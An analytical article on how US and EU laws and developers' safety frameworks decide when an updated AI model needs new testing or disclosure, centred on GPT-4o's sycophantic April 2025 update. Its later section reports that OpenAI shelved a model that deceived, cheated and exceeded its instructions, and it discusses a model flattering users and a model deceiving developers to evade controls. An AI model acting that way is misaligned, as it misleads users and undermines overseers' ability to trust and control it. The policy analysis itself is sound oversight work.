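New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. As under SB 53, large developers will explain in their own frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

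The main difference for updates is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that this office can adopt rules to implement the law. It could define "substantially modified" by rule, for example by listing the kinds of retraining that always require a report. Because companies rarely release separate versions for one state, such a rule could in practice apply nationwide.

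### Consumer law

Consumer protection law may cover undisclosed changes that AI laws miss, because it applies even when there is no catastrophic risk. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC generally treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

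A company's legal risk therefore depends partly on what it has promised. A provider that advertised a fixed snapshot and then replaced its weights would be an obvious target for a legal claim. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, so a later silent update could expose it to a claim it wouldn't otherwise have faced. A claim is harder to make against a company that has always told users its app will change. An undisclosed change could still count as unfair if it caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh, but a change that made a chatbot slightly worse would rarely meet that test.

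The EU's 2019 directive on digital content has a more specific rule. A company that supplies a digital service over time can make changes beyond those needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains them clearly. If a change makes the service more than slightly worse to use, the company must give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then cancel within 30 days, unless they can keep the old version at no extra cost.

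These rules seem to fit a consumer app such as ChatGPT well. Many people would have welcomed the option to keep the old version when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. But it's unclear how a court would judge a change in a chatbot's manner, since some users liked GPT-4o's flattery and others found it unbearable. The directive protects consumers, not businesses, so Marlow would have to rely on its contract with the provider.

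### What triggers new tests inside the companies

Because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the wording of those frameworks now has legal force. Companies revise them often, so the date of a version matters.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It covers an update if the update could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include a small update that turns out to be much more capable than expected and a major new feature that makes earlier safety reports outdated. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

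Anthropic used to have the most precise trigger for reassessing a model. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment if a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold since the last assessment. It also required one once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, so a series of small updates couldn't go untested indefinitely. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one based on risk reports every three to six months.

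Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

These triggers share a weakness in that they mostly apply to models that have become more capable. The April update changed GPT-4o's propensities by making it more eager to please, so OpenAI could have followed its framework fully and still released it. OpenAI has since added other checks, and in October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases.

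Companies have some freedom to decide when an update gets its own system card. The April 2025 update didn't get one. OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 changed how GPT-5 responded to people in distress, but OpenAI didn't publish an addendum to the existing card until more than three weeks after the release. Anthropic revised the card for Fable 5 when it made the hidden safeguard visible. Anthropic has argued that a transparency law should require developers to update their system cards after a substantial modification, which leaves open what "substantial" means.

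### The version OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The model was due in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

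Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, so the problem with Astra didn't stop the whole 6.1 generation.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI has kept its May 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a launch. In April 2025 it had overruled its uneasy testers, but this time the test results revealed the problem. Deception by a model that works alone is a more obvious danger than flattery, though, so the decision doesn't show that a poor sycophancy score would also block a launch.

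Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. This is a strong objection because the company bears the cost of every delay and decides what counts as passing. But an outside regulator would need its own tests and access to the model before release, and the EU, California and New York laws don't require a regulator's approval for release. The EU's code would have required OpenAI to complete a risk assessment before releasing Astra, but OpenAI itself would have decided whether the risks were acceptable.

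SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for Astra, because that duty begins when a developer releases a model to others. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Whether OpenAI had to report Astra's deception therefore depends on whether it happened in such a test. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

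### The April 2025 update under today's rules

Several of these rules would not apply to GPT-4o. OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the AI Act, and outside estimates put its training compute below California's threshold. The table therefore describes a case in which OpenAI makes the same kind of update to a new model that is large enough for all the rules to apply.

| Rule | Would it require new tests? | Who would have to be told? |
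|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Full assessment only if OpenAI had reason to doubt its case on systemic risk | The AI Office, if the report changed |
| EU digital content directive | No | Consumers, and in advance if the change made the service clearly worse |
| SB 53 | Only those in OpenAI's own framework | The public, if OpenAI considered the change substantial |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
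| AB 2013 | No | The public, but only about training data |
| FTC Act | No | Nobody by default, but silence could break an earlier promise |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Probably not, without a large gain in capability | Nobody outside the company |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a proper test. OpenAI had changed the model's propensities through further post-training, and the code gives a nearly identical change as an example. Every signatory must consider the risk of harmful manipulation, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health. Some testers thought the model felt "slightly off", which arguably gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to examine it again.

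OpenAI could have answered that it expected a subtle change, that its safety tests looked good and that flattery isn't the kind of large-scale manipulation the code refers to. It had no sycophancy score that could have shown otherwise, and a company can more easily conclude that nothing material has changed when it doesn't measure the problem.

Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably have published a web page with a release date, a list of uses and a summary of catastrophic risks, but no mention of flattery. AB 2013 might have led OpenAI to disclose that it was training on users' feedback, which would have given experts a useful clue but meant little to most users.

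The EU's deadlines also allow more time than the April episode lasted. If OpenAI had completed an updated Model Report on 24 April, the day the rollout began, it could have waited until at least 1 May to give the AI Office access. It had withdrawn the update by then.
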